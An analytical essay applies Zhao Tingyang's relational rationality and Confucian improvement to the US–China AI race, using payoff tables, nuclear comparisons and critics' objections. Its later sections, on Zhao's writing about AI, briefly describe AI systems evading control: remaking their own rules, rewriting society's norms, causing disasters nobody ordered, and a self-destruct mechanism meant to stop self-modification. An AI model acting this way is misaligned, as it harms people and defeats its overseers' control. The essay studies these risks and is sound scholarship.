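The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945. In August 1949 the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested its first bomb, which closely followed an American design. Within a couple of decades each country could destroy the other. Building the bomb to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union had left the United States exposed to the same weapon, much as Zhao would predict.

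Nuclear weapons, however, only partly fit this test. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, four years before any other country had one, and the Soviet test didn't undo whatever it gained by this. Copying was also far from universal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and they have generally tried to keep others from getting them. A strategy can therefore benefit its inventor for some time if it is expensive to copy and the inventor works to keep it that way.

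Pfannkuche raised a deeper problem in Berlin. He pointed out that in Zhao's book, self-interested players find it hard to trust each other, yet their game reaches a stable equilibrium once they run out of clever ideas. Stability is therefore possible without trust, as in mutual nuclear deterrence. If each side can still destroy the other after a first strike, neither gains by attacking. Copying itself produces this stability, because an attack that might have benefited the attacker in 1946 would have been suicidal in 1986, when both sides had such arsenals.

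Zhao had already listed deterrence, along with sanctions and cold war, among the hostile strategies that he thinks have never resolved any deep conflict. Zhao and colleagues record that he prefers relational rationality mainly because it rules out war. Deterrence leaves war possible every year, and if the yearly chance of failure is 1%, the chance of getting through fifty years is only about 60%. But Pfannkuche is still right that universal copying of a hostile strategy doesn't have to end in ruin, and two governments that distrust each other may reasonably prefer a tense equilibrium to a cooperative plan that could fail.

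An AI race would probably be harder to stabilise this way. A badly aligned AI could cause a disaster that nobody ordered, whereas a missile has to be launched. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a war expecting to win.

### How quickly rivals copy AI

A rival can immediately copy the leader's decision to race, but copying the capabilities of the leader's models takes longer, and the leader keeps its advantage until the rival catches up.

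So far, imitation hasn't taken very long. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that worked through hard problems at length before answering. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it reported to be about as good as o1, and let anyone download it. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models.

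Some of this catching up comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

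If the official is right, American labs could slow the copying a good deal by restricting who uses their best models. Outsiders couldn't distil a lab's strongest model if the lab kept it for its own research. If the other two are right, restricting access would help less, because Chinese engineers would still make many of the same discoveries themselves.

Withholding advanced chips is another attempt to make the American lead harder to copy. Zhao would expect it to backfire, even if Washington did it together with friendly democracies. His 2008 paper discusses three "cultures" of international politics that the political scientist Alexander Wendt distinguished. In a Hobbesian culture states treat each other as enemies, in a Lockean one they compete instead of fighting, and in a Kantian one friends form alliances. Zhao thinks all three fail the imitation test because each shuts somebody out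 and the outsiders will respond in kind, and that only turning enemies into friends passes. China could respond to the chip controls by building its own chips, forming its own bloc and withholding things that the Americans need. That seems likely enough, but whether it would leave the Americans worse off depends on how much the controls delay China and on what the United States does with the time.

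### Could a lead become permanent?

The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, treated as yearly, give a rough idea of how long a lead has to last for racing to be worthwhile. A racer gets 5 a year until its rival catches up and 1 a year after that, while each side would get 3 a year if neither raced.

| Length of the lead | Racer's total over forty years |
|---|---|
| Six months | 42 |
| Four years | 56 |
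| Twenty years | 120 |
| Permanent | 200 |

Mutual restraint yields 120 over the same period, so racing only matches that if the lead lasts twenty years. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and AI models today are only a few months apart.

Now suppose that the leader makes its lead permanent with probability *q*, and that otherwise the rival catches up almost at once. Racing then brings about 40 + 160*q*, which is more than 120 when *q* is above one half. These figures may overstate the value of restraint, because they assume that the rival would hold back too, and the value of racing, because they leave out accidents.

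Racing fails Zhao's test if rivals copy the leader before it can use its lead, and passes if the leader can make its lead permanent before they catch up.

The case for a permanent lead starts with the intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. Some analysts worry that the leader could then find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the follower's nuclear deterrent, and the leader could then forbid its rival to catch up.

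The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. He argues that countermeasures could defeat such plans and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Some expect spies to make any advantage short-lived, as they helped to do with the atomic bomb. Sceptics also point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. A leader with a three-month head start would have to design a missile shield, build it and trust it with the country's survival before the follower had comparable AI.

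The record of copying supports the sceptics, but it comes mostly from a period when people did most of the research, so it is weak evidence about a period when AI does most of it. The sceptics' points about factories and countermeasures are more useful, because they would apply even if research became very fast. A permanent lead looks possible but hard to achieve, and I don't see how anyone could be confident that *q* is above one half.

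Zhao's history of China contains an uncomfortable precedent. For centuries, strong states dominated the late Zhou world in turn, but none could keep its position. In 221 BC, Qin finished conquering the others and replaced the tianxia system with an empire. The Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years later, but the tianxia system never came back, and the conquered states had no chance to copy Qin's strategy. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be like that conquest can accept everything Zhao says about imitation and still want to race.

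But a rival who expects to end up like the states that Qin conquered has a strong reason to act before the lead becomes permanent. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. A more convincing case for a permanent lead therefore makes the months before it more dangerous, and the leader has to survive them. The leader also has to keep control of the AI it builds, because otherwise the AI will hold the permanent lead.

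## Confucian improvement: a change in which everyone gains

A racer who hopes for a permanent lead wants something only one side can have. Relational rationality doesn't quite rule this out, because a dominant power might keep everyone else perfectly peaceful. Zhao relies on Confucian improvement to rule it out.

Zhao takes the principle from a line in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius (6.30 in many modern editions). A disciple asks whether someone who gave generously to the people and helped them all would count as humane. Confucius answers that such a person would be a sage. He adds that a humane person who wants to stand helps others to stand, and one who wants to succeed helps others to succeed.

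Most translators present this as a description of good character. Zhao told Pfannkuche in Berlin that the usual translations are misleading, and offered "to be improved iff let others improved", where "iff" means "if and only if". The Chinese is looser. The word joining the two halves, *er*, means something like "and" or "and so", and the line doesn't imply that a humane person can't succeed while somebody else fails. Zhao also told Pfannkuche that he had developed the line further, and in a note to his 2009 paper he calls his version an extension of a Confucian golden rule.

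Zhao may have wanted something stricter, an "if and only if" that allows no exceptions, because he had earlier criticized Confucian ethics for lacking universal principles. In *The self and the other*, Zhao (2008) argued that such principles always disappear once somebody applies them to particular circumstances.

### What the formula permits

Zhao's wording has changed. In 2009 he described two "strategies of harmony" for any players X and Y. In a Confucian equilibrium, X benefits if Y benefits and loses if Y loses. In a Confucian improvement, X attains fulfilment if Y does, so promoting Y's fulfilment becomes X's dominant strategy (the best choice whatever Y does). By the Berlin meeting he had a single "if and only if" formula.

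Write *g* for the change in a party's payoff. The formula then requires, for every party *i*:

*gᵢ* > 0 if and only if *gⱼ* > 0 for every other party *j*.

If one party gains, all the others must gain too. So a change satisfies the formula if either everybody gains or nobody does.

Zhao says Confucian improvement is a better standard than Pareto's because under it everyone gets a Pareto improvement if anyone does. Pfannkuche asked what that could mean. The question is fair, because a Pareto improvement is a change in everyone's position taken together, so one person can't have one alone. The only sensible reading is that each person ends up better off. Economists already call that a strict Pareto improvement, so Confucian improvement isn't a new way of judging outcomes.

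The other half of the formula is a problem because it allows changes in which nobody gains. Suppose A and B have 10 each and a change moves them to (10, 4). The formula holds because neither has gained, although B has lost more than half of what it had. The 2009 wording would exclude this case, because X is supposed to lose if Y loses. But it wouldn't exclude (5, 5), where the two sides have sabotaged each other and lost equally.

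Anyone using the formula only to identify improvements can fix this by requiring that at least one party gains, since the formula then requires everyone to gain. But a rule about what parties may do also needs a clause against harm. Relational rationality can supply one, because mutual sabotage is what rivals should avoid under it. So could the ancient philosopher Laozi, whom Zhao often cites. In *Social Value, Market Efficiency and Income Distribution*, the economist Ju Jiandong matches the Pareto improvement to Laozi's line that heaven's way is to benefit and not to harm.

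### Linking the gains in advance

Confucian improvement is more distinctive as a rule for institutions. Zhao wants an arrangement under which neither party can gain unless the other does. By contrast, two companies may move from (10, 10) to (12, 13) in a good year without doing anything for each other. Both have gained, but only by luck, and next year one may grow at the other's expense.

The simplest arrangement of this kind is to pool the proceeds and split them equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0, so pooling gives them 2.5 each. In the other outcomes, both players already get the same payoff, so pooling changes nothing.

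| Prisoner's dilemma with pooled payoffs | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation has become the dominant strategy, as Zhao's 2009 definition requires. Both A and B do better in every other cell than under mutual defection.

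Confucian improvement doesn't require either side to be generous. Zhang (2022), in *Morality In Politics*, finds the same feature in Zhao's ideal regime, whose members prefer morality only when greater benefits depend on it. Zhang concludes that morality there has become a tool instead of a universal law, and compares Zhao with Machiavelli. Rivals who don't trust each other's motives should probably welcome this, though it may disappoint a Confucian.

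Pooling weakens incentives, though, because a company that pays the full cost of extra work and keeps half the proceeds will do less of it. The parties also need payoffs that they can hand over. Money is easy to split, but a country can't transfer half of its military security, or half of the prestige of having built superintelligence first. And somebody has to make sure that both sides contribute.

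### Four changes from (10, 10)

Suppose again that A and B have 10 each, and assume for now that neither cares what the other gets. The table compares four possible changes.

| New payoffs | Total | Pareto improvement | Confucian improvement | Kaldor-Hicks improvement | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 10) | 22 | Yes | No | Yes | 10, unchanged |
| (11, 19) | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11, higher |
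| (15, 8) | 23 | No | No | Yes | 8, lower |
| (12, 11) | 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11, higher |

The move from (10, 10) to (12, 10) is a Pareto improvement, because A gains 2 and B loses nothing. Zhao wouldn't count it as a Confucian improvement, because B doesn't gain. He would count a move to (11, 19), where both gain, although B gains nine times as much as A. Zhao accepts such inequality. He told Gosepath that Confucian improvement doesn't promise everyone the same level of well-being, and that total equality might bring about the "heat death" of civilisation.

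At (15, 8), A gains 5 and B loses 2, so Pareto's test can't rank this against the starting point. According to de Jasay's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?*, economists in the new welfare economics of the 1930s came to regard adding up different people's satisfaction as nonsense. That left them with Pareto's test, and since most policies hurt somebody, they could recommend very little.

Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that the winners from a change *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A could pay B anything between 2 and 5, so (15, 8) passes even if A pays nothing. If A does pay 3, the result is (12, 11), which is a Confucian improvement. So in cases like this one, Zhao's standard amounts to Kaldor-Hicks with the compensation actually paid.

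Governments have sometimes paid such compensation. In *The Pareto Improvement as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, the Peking University economist Yao Yang (2015) describes how Taiwan's government bought land from landlords and distributed it to farmers with little or none. The landlords received bonds in public enterprises, so interest replaced their rent. Yao argues that total output rose because farmers tend to work harder on their own land, and that some of the increase could go to the landlords.

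The last column shows the core of John Rawls's difference principle, which permits an inequality only if it benefits the people who are worst off. This is a simplification, because Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions, after everyone has equal basic liberties. From (10, 10), his ranking looks much like Zhao's, but the two can differ when the starting point is unequal. Suppose A has 20 and B has 5. Rawls would favour a move to (15, 10) because it doubles the lowest payoff, but it isn't a Confucian improvement because A loses. A move to (40, 6) is a Confucian improvement, although B gains only 1 instead of 5.

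In Berlin, Zhao accused Rawls of miscalculating. Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Zhao thinks that people who strictly avoided risk would choose equal shares for everyone, which is close to communism and not what Rawls wanted. But someone who fears ending up in the worst position should prefer (11, 19) to (10, 10), because even the person in the worst position gets 11. Equal shares are the better choice only if inequality can't raise the smallest share. Yao cites a proof by Amartya Sen that raising the worst-off as far as possible leads to complete equality, but the proof applies to an economy in which people's dealings with each other no longer create new surplus.

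### When each side minds the other's gain

Racers usually mind what the other side gains. Suppose A gains *a* and B gains *b*, and each subtracts *k* times the other's gain from its own. A's net result is then *a* − *kb*, and B's is *b* − *ka*. If *k* is 0, neither cares how much the other gains. If *k* is 1, each minds a gain by its rival as much as it values an equal gain of its own.

For both results to be positive, *a* has to be more than *kb*, and *b* more than *ka*. When *k* is between 0 and 1, this means that both sides must gain and that

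*k* < *a*/*b* < 1/*k*.

| Gains (*a*, *b*) | *k* | A's net result | B's net result | Both satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| (1, 9) | 0.5 | −3.5 | 8.5 | No |
| (2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | No |
| (4, 6) | 0.9 | −1.4 | 2.4 | No |
| (5, 5) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| (5, 5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The gains of (1, 9) come from the earlier move to (11, 19), which passed every test when neither side minded the other's success. Even the compensated deal, (12, 11), now leaves B no more satisfied than it was at the start. For both to be satisfied, A would have to give B more than 3 but less than 4. In general, each side needs more than *k*/(1 + *k*) of the total gain, which is a third when *k* is 0.5 and about 47% when *k* is 0.9.

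When *k* is 1, the two net results always add up to zero, so no change can satisfy both sides. When *k* is above 1, two rivals can both regard their mutual ruin as an improvement. If *k* is 1.5 and each side loses 2, for example, each has a net result of −2 + 3 = 1. A clause against harm therefore has to count what each side actually loses and ignore its pleasure in the other's losses.

Very hostile rivals have few or no Confucian improvements available until their hostility falls, which is probably the best reason for Zhao to put relational rationality first.

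Larger gains don't help by themselves, because the condition depends only on their ratio. If advanced AI multiplied both sides' gains by a hundred, (1, 9) would become (100, 900), and A would still object. People who expect AI to create so much wealth that nobody will need to fight over it are in effect assuming that *k* will fall as everyone gets richer, which might happen but doesn't follow from the larger gains alone.

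*k* depends on what the rival gains as well as on ill will. A government can reasonably dislike a rival's gain if the rival could use it as a weapon. It has much less reason to worry about a rival's new cancer drug than about its new missile guidance system, so *k* can be low for some gains even between countries on bad terms.

The two sides' figures may also differ. If A's is *k*₁ and B's is *k*₂, the ratio *a*/*b* has to lie between *k*₁ and 1/*k*₂. Suppose B is fully hostile, with a figure of 1, and A is fairly relaxed at 0.2. A's restraint makes some changes acceptable to both, even though B hasn't changed. But B, the more hostile side, gains more than A in all of them, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate its hostility.

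### Better off than what?

Müller asked Zhao how to define an advantage, and from what baseline to measure it. She didn't think abstract principles such as Confucian improvement could show which terms of cooperation were fair. She asked whether fairness also depended on material or institutional conditions, and whether people could derive those conditions from the logic of cooperation or would have to choose them democratically.

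Zhao called the question profound and answered with his argument from existence to coexistence. According to Zhao and colleagues, the argument ends by deriving Confucian improvement from the need for mutual safety. This derivation gives a reason to want everyone to gain, but it does not give Müller a baseline.

Whether an agreement counts as a Confucian improvement can depend on the baseline. Suppose the leader in the AI race now has a payoff of 12 and the follower has 8. An unrestrained race would reduce these to 6 and 4, while an agreement would change them to 10 and 9. Compared with today, the leader loses 2, so the agreement is not a Confucian improvement. Compared with the unrestrained race, it is one, because the leader gains 4 and the follower gains 5.

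The race seems the better baseline for judging an agreement, since today's positions won't last if the agreement fails. But it depends on a prediction that the parties may not share. A leader who expects to win the race will replace that 6 with 20 and no longer see any gain in the agreement.

A baseline of "whatever happens without a deal" also rewards threats. Suppose the leader threatens to sabotage the follower's data centres unless the follower signs, and the sabotage would leave the follower with 1. Any agreement that gives the follower 2 then counts as a gain, even though it has 8 today. Zhao could exclude this by combining his principles and measuring gains from what would happen if neither side committed hostile acts. The parties would then need to agree on which acts are hostile, and Celikates had already asked who gets to decide such questions.

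### Slavery, capitalism and long domination

Pfannkuche doubted that the principle had much to do with justice. He pointed out that even slavery leaves room for Pareto improvements. He added that a capitalist can follow the line in the *Analects* by pursuing his own goals in a way that gives other people jobs and incomes, but that this doesn't make a capitalist society just.

To illustrate the objection with numbers, suppose a master has 20 and a slave has 2. Slightly better food makes the slave more productive, and they move to (22, 3), so both gain. Freeing the slave might move them to (12, 12), which isn't a Confucian improvement because the master loses, unless someone compensates him. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid the owners £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

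Zhao conceded that a change in which everyone gains might not produce a fully just society. He guessed that Pfannkuche was thinking of equality, and replied that philosophers had attached too many conflicting demands to that idea. He still ranked Confucian improvement above Pareto improvement and Kaldor-Hicks efficiency.

But the main trouble with slavery is that one person owns another, not that the master has more. Yao makes this point by citing the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who concluded that slaves in the American South ate better than free workers in the North. Other historians have disputed their figures, but Yao's argument doesn't depend on them, because a slave who eats well is still a slave.

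Zhao could have given a better answer by using his proposal that everyone receives human rights at birth. If the baseline includes those rights, slavery is already a loss for the slave, and ending it restores what the master took. That seems right, but then the rights would be what justifies ending slavery, and Confucian improvement would apply only once they were in place.

Gosepath agreed with Zhao that Confucian improvement is better than Pareto improvement, which he thought far too weak. But he saw nothing in Confucian improvement to guarantee that people gain equally or end up equally well off. A dominant party could still keep its position, especially if an ideology made its rule look legitimate, while the others submitted in return for small benefits.

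This could also happen gradually. Suppose A and B start at (10, 10), and every year A gains 9 and B gains 1. Each year's change is a Confucian improvement. After ten years they are at (100, 20), and A may be strong enough to ignore the rule.

B would have prevented this if it had minded A's gains even a little, because with these gains B objects as soon as its *k* is above one ninth. So the concern for relative gains that blocks many improvements also protects weaker parties, and a theory that only required them to stop comparing would remove that protection.

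Zhao replied to Gosepath that he wasn't promising a perfect world, and that perfect things are fragile. But more equal gains would also help with rivalry. If both sides gain the same amount, the ratio of their gains is 1, which satisfies them both for every *k* below 1. Zhao's distaste for equality therefore weakens his theory most between near-enemies, who need it most. The two sides would still need a common measure of their gains, which is hard to find when one wants security and the other wants markets.

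### Vetoes and the plain Pareto improvement

A rule that requires everyone to gain gives a veto to anyone who wouldn't. If three parties could move from (10, 10, 10) to (15, 15, 10), the third could block the change even though it would lose nothing. Tianxia includes everyone, so in principle the rule covers more than eight billion people, and almost any change would leave some of them no better off.

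The parties can get around some vetoes by paying a party that wouldn't otherwise gain, or by judging several changes as a package, so that a party that gains nothing from one change this year gains from another next year. Both methods lead to bargaining. If the total gain is 10 and two parties can't proceed without a third, the third can hold out for nearly all of the gain.

Zhao told Gosepath that he hoped Confucian improvement would help avoid several problems of individualism, including the tragedy of the anticommons. In an anticommons, a resource goes to waste because too many owners can each forbid its use. Including this problem is odd, since Confucian improvement lets everyone forbid a change, which seems more likely to cause the problem than to prevent it.

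Zhao told Müller that no existing constitution had everyone's consent and that 100% agreement is almost impossible, so the nearest thing to it is a system people have chosen rationally. He could add that gaining from a change isn't the same as agreeing to it. Under his "smart democracy", voters choose what they want and two committees of scholars decide which of those choices are feasible. A similar committee could rule that a party had gained, whatever the party said. This would stop people from pretending to have gained nothing, but it wouldn't help when somebody really can't gain. It's also hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting such a ruling about its own interests.

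In an AI race, some useful changes are bound to hurt somebody. Closing a reckless lab, for example, makes its owners worse off. The other parties could buy them out, but paying reckless labs to close will lead more labs to act recklessly.

Yao's paper makes a good case for the weaker standard, though it doesn't mention Zhao. Yao applies the Pareto improvement to values instead of people, so a society improves if it advances at least one value, such as equality, efficiency or liberty, without weakening any other. He thinks each of the main theories of justice picks out one part of what people care about, and that they can't all be fully realised at once. No amount of one value makes up for a loss of another, so it makes sense for a society to advance whichever values it can without damaging the rest.

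His main example is China's economic reform, where the principle mostly meant raising efficiency without hurting those who benefited from the old system. Dual-track pricing kept planned prices alongside market prices. This protected the state-owned firms' existing interests while a market grew around them, and new rural enterprises took advantage of it. Under Zhao's rule, the reform would not qualify if even one firm merely kept what it had.

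Yao admits that his principle, like Zhao's, depends on where a society starts. A society that resembles serfdom may have no way to improve one value without weakening another. He relies on open discussion to keep societies away from such extremes, and on new technology to make new improvements possible. He also allows that a revolution could count as a Pareto improvement if people revise their values. This concession gives up much of the protection that made the principle attractive.

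The plain Pareto improvement works best among people who don't much mind each other's success. Between rivals it often isn't available. If A moves from 10 to 12 while B stays at 10, and *k* is 0.5, B counts this as a loss of 1 and will resist it. Zhao's stricter rule comes closer to what rivals would accept, but it also allows (11, 19), which A would reject. Both sides in a race would probably sign an agreement willingly only if it gave them fairly similar gains, which neither Zhao's principle nor Pareto's requires.

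## What Zhao has written about artificial intelligence

Zhao has written about AI since at least 2018, but he worries most about conflict between people and machines, not between the countries or companies that build them.

### Self-awareness as the danger

In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated a long essay by Zhao on superintelligence. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compared Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. According to Ding, Zhao separates near dangers from distant ones. The near dangers are unemployment, people's growing alienation from each other, AI weapons, and a paradox about self-driving cars. The distant one is superintelligence, which Zhao sees as a threat to human existence.

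AI weapons come closest to the subject of a race, but the only competition in Ding's summary is between people and a superintelligence over resources. Zhao proposes boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that neither has to take energy from the other. That would help only if they competed for nothing else, and a superintelligence might also need land or metals. Cheap electricity would also let its makers run more computers and build it sooner.

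Zhao (2019) argued in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness, not its capacity. An AI that could reflect on its own system could remake that system with new rules, especially if it invented a language as versatile as human language. He thinks an AI that could learn human desires, emotions and values would be the most dangerous, because all hostility is based on desires and values.

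Many AI researchers hope for nearly the opposite, that AI will learn what people value and act accordingly. Zhao has a point, since people fight over what they value, and an AI that learned to want status or revenge might fight too. But an AI without such desires could also do great harm. For example, it could black out a city because its makers told it to finish a task whatever the consequences.

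Zhao took the argument further in *The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble*, an essay for the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a Chinese collection from March 2020. In the essay's Chinese title, the gamble is one nobody can trust. Zhao argues that machines have always surpassed people at particular jobs, and that greater power doesn't make a machine a threat as long as it lacks self-awareness. He considers a program that beats everyone at the board game Go just an interesting robot. He also doubts that better technology alone will produce self-awareness. He argues that viruses and fish have evolved almost to perfection without becoming a higher kind of being, and he suspects that AI won't become one unless scientists design it to.

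Some of Zhao's evidence is out of date. He expected a computer asked for the last digit of pi to calculate forever, whereas people know when to drop a question. Today's chatbots answer that pi has no last digit. He also predicted that AI would one day answer questions such as the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, but he thought this would be computation and not thinking. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. There was no earlier proof to copy, so it's hard to maintain that AI only calculates faster than people do.

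Zhao also makes a more theoretical argument. He compares a computer to a formal system in mathematics, which he says couldn't reflect on itself until the logician Kurt Gödel forced it to. But logicians have known since the 1930s that a program can obtain a complete description of itself and work with it. Following fixed rules therefore doesn't prevent a machine from examining itself, though this isn't self-awareness.

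In *The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits*, Qin Zizhong objects that Zhao only defines human self-consciousness, without showing how an AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop a race in time, because two governments can't easily agree to stop short of self-aware AI if neither can tell how close it is. They could at least measure what a model can do. An AI's capabilities also seem dangerous enough without self-awareness. The OpenAI–Hugging Face attack, for example, was dangerous whether or not the AI agents behind it were self-aware.

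### Why people don't stop

Zhao thinks that in developing AI, people are using rational thinking to pursue an irrational goal. He traces this goal to the modern idea that human beings define themselves. If people are free to decide what they are, then nothing in nature, history or society can rule out remaking themselves, and everyone will choose the most capable version available. By this logic, AI and gene editing were almost inevitable.

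Zhao also compares the development of AI to the creation story. God could safely make creatures with free will because he remained infinitely more powerful than they were. People are now trying to make free creatures that will be more powerful than themselves.

Zhao gives two reasons why people continue to develop AI despite the danger. The first is that few people can resist the attraction of growth and liberation, even if it leads to destruction. The second is that choices that are rational for individuals may not add up to a rational choice for humanity.

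The second reason resembles the prisoner's dilemma and is the closest Zhao comes to explaining the danger of AI by competition. But the people he describes want the technology for what it offers, not because they fear being overtaken, and they would still want it if nobody else did.

One way to tell this kind of temptation from a race is to imagine that a lab's rivals disappear. A lab that was only racing would slow down, while one that was only tempted would carry on as before. The leading labs probably have both motives. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, which suggests that Anthropic would go more slowly without competitors. He also considers a halt undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits, so Anthropic would presumably still build it.

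To the extent that temptation is the problem, relational rationality won't solve it. Two governments on excellent terms could build a self-aware AI together. Confucian improvement wouldn't stop them either if both expected to gain, although that expectation might be badly wrong. Reducing hostility can remove a reason to rush, but people also need some way to refuse a technology that everybody wants.

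### A bomb and a world authority

Ding describes Zhao's technical remedy as a kind of bomb that destroys an AI if it tries to modify its own programming. Zhao returned to self-destruct mechanisms in his 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*. The myth is the arrival of a self-aware "super AI" more capable than AGI, and the elegy is for humanity. Xuejian Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* that such an AI could change both its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs. Zhao wants the self-destruct mechanism in place to protect human existence.

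A bomb that goes off when an AI changes its own code might not go off when the AI writes the code for its successor, and AI already writes much of that code at the leading labs. A broader trigger could cover this too, but a lab that accepted it could no longer use AI to build better AI. Few labs would agree to that unless their rivals did too.

Zhao's political remedy is tianxia. According to Zhou, Zhao thinks the world needs a new form of politics to control capital and power, and that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. Zhou adds that such a system could use global authority to limit any high-risk behaviour. Capital and power help drive the AI race, but controlling them from above is a different task from persuading two rivals to hold back.

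Zhao had made part of this case in Berlin in 2019. As Zhao and colleagues record, he told Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at Dortmund, that nobody can effectively control a global problem at the local level. His examples were nuclear weapons, climate change, global economic crises, AI and genetic engineering. He doesn't think the United Nations can control such problems, because its power doesn't exceed that of its member states. Tianxia would have that power, while states kept control of their domestic affairs.

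AI makes it difficult to separate domestic affairs from those of the world authority. A data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia looks like a domestic affair, but a model trained there could endanger people everywhere. If the authority had to wait until the model caused trouble abroad, it might act too late, but to act earlier it would need to inspect computers, and perhaps research, inside every country.

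Such inspection could contribute to something else Zhao fears, a new despotism that would rule through technology. He told Neuhäuser that he could hear its footsteps. People had expected the internet to create a free and democratic society, he said, but it had amplified prejudice, rumours and hatred and left privacy open to attack. An authority able to find and close any dangerous lab could also watch a great many people. Zhao's smart democracy offers some protection, because its expert committees could only approve or reject what voters had already chosen. But this check covers only the choice of policies, so it would not limit how officials used the tools afterwards.

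By 2024 Zhao was also asking whether people could cooperate with AI. He told his Russian interviewer that this would be among the important political questions of the future, as would whether people and AI could develop "transsubjectivity". He uses the word for an ethics that doesn't start from one party's point of view, and his example is the revised golden rule, which forbids doing to others what they wouldn't like.

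That rule only makes sense if the AI has likes and dislikes. Yet in 2019 Zhao had called an AI that could learn human desires the most dangerous kind. An AI with dislikes would presumably also object to having a bomb inside it. Zhao may have to choose between keeping AI free of desires so that people can control it and allowing it the desires that would let people treat it as a partner.

### Needing AI in order to govern AI

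In Berlin, Zhao listed the internet, quantum technology, controlled nuclear fusion, AI and a common currency among the material conditions for tianxia. This means that tianxia, which is supposed to govern AI, can't exist until AI is already advanced.

This is circular only if the AI needed to establish tianxia is the same as the AI that tianxia has to control. Zhao can deny this because he distinguishes capable AI from self-aware AI. People could first build powerful AI without self-awareness, use it to help establish tianxia, and then rely on tianxia to prevent self-aware AI. Zhao doesn't set out this sequence, but it fits what he says.

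It would work only if the AI of the first stage were safe enough to live with and tianxia were established before anyone built dangerous AI. The first condition is doubtful if capacity is itself a danger. The second looks even harder to meet, because tianxia can't be established until all its requirements are met, while a single lab could build a dangerous AI.

Suppose advanced AI, quantum technology, fusion and a world currency each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by a certain date. The chance that all four will be ready is about 6%. If four labs each have an independent 50% chance of building a dangerous AI by then, the chance that at least one will do so is about 94%. These figures are only illustrative, and the events wouldn't really be independent. Better AI might speed up work on fusion, for example, but it would also speed up the labs. Zhao also says that tianxia would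 require substantial changes to countries' political systems, which AI can't simply bring about.

Waiting for AI could even encourage a race. A government that wanted tianxia might conclude that building AI quickly would serve the world. If it built AI first, it would be in a strong position to write the world's constitution, which would be an unwelcome answer to Debray's question about who sets the system up.

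Zhao might mean instead that AI has to come first because its dangers will convince people that they need a world order. He said in Berlin that the further technology develops, the more the world needs tianxia, and he told the Russian journal that global challenges might force people to rethink how they coexist. That is possible, but people don't always get the institutions they need. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and the arms race went ahead.

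In June 2026, Fudan University (2026) published Zhao's recommendation of a book by Yang Qingfeng on the risks of superintelligence. Zhao praised the book but added that all strategies for responding to superintelligence, which taken literally includes his own, have shortcomings and may prove ineffective. He hoped that "time will be willing to wait for humanity". Slowing the AI race would provide some of that time, and rivals could agree to slow down without first having fusion power or a world currency.

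### Applying the two principles to a race

In both the Berlin exchange and the Russian interview, Zhao defines relational rationality and Confucian improvement and discusses AI, but he doesn't apply either principle to an AI race. Ding's summary and Zhou's review don't describe such an application either. Using the principles to advise rival labs or governments therefore extends Zhao's theory, and he might not welcome that, since he says tianxia is not a political strategy.

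It is still reasonable to extend relational rationality to the AI race. The idea is meant to apply wherever parties can badly hurt each other, and Zhao himself counts AI weapons among the near dangers. An American and a Chinese lab can consider whether they would be safer if each had less to fear from the other, even if they don't share his views on machine consciousness.

Bing Song, who edited the 2020 collection, comes closer than Zhao to discussing the race, but does not use his two principles. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she calls for an end to "our zero-sum competition mentality". She thinks the best chance of developing human-friendly AI is for people to become more compassionate and more committed to an inclusive world.

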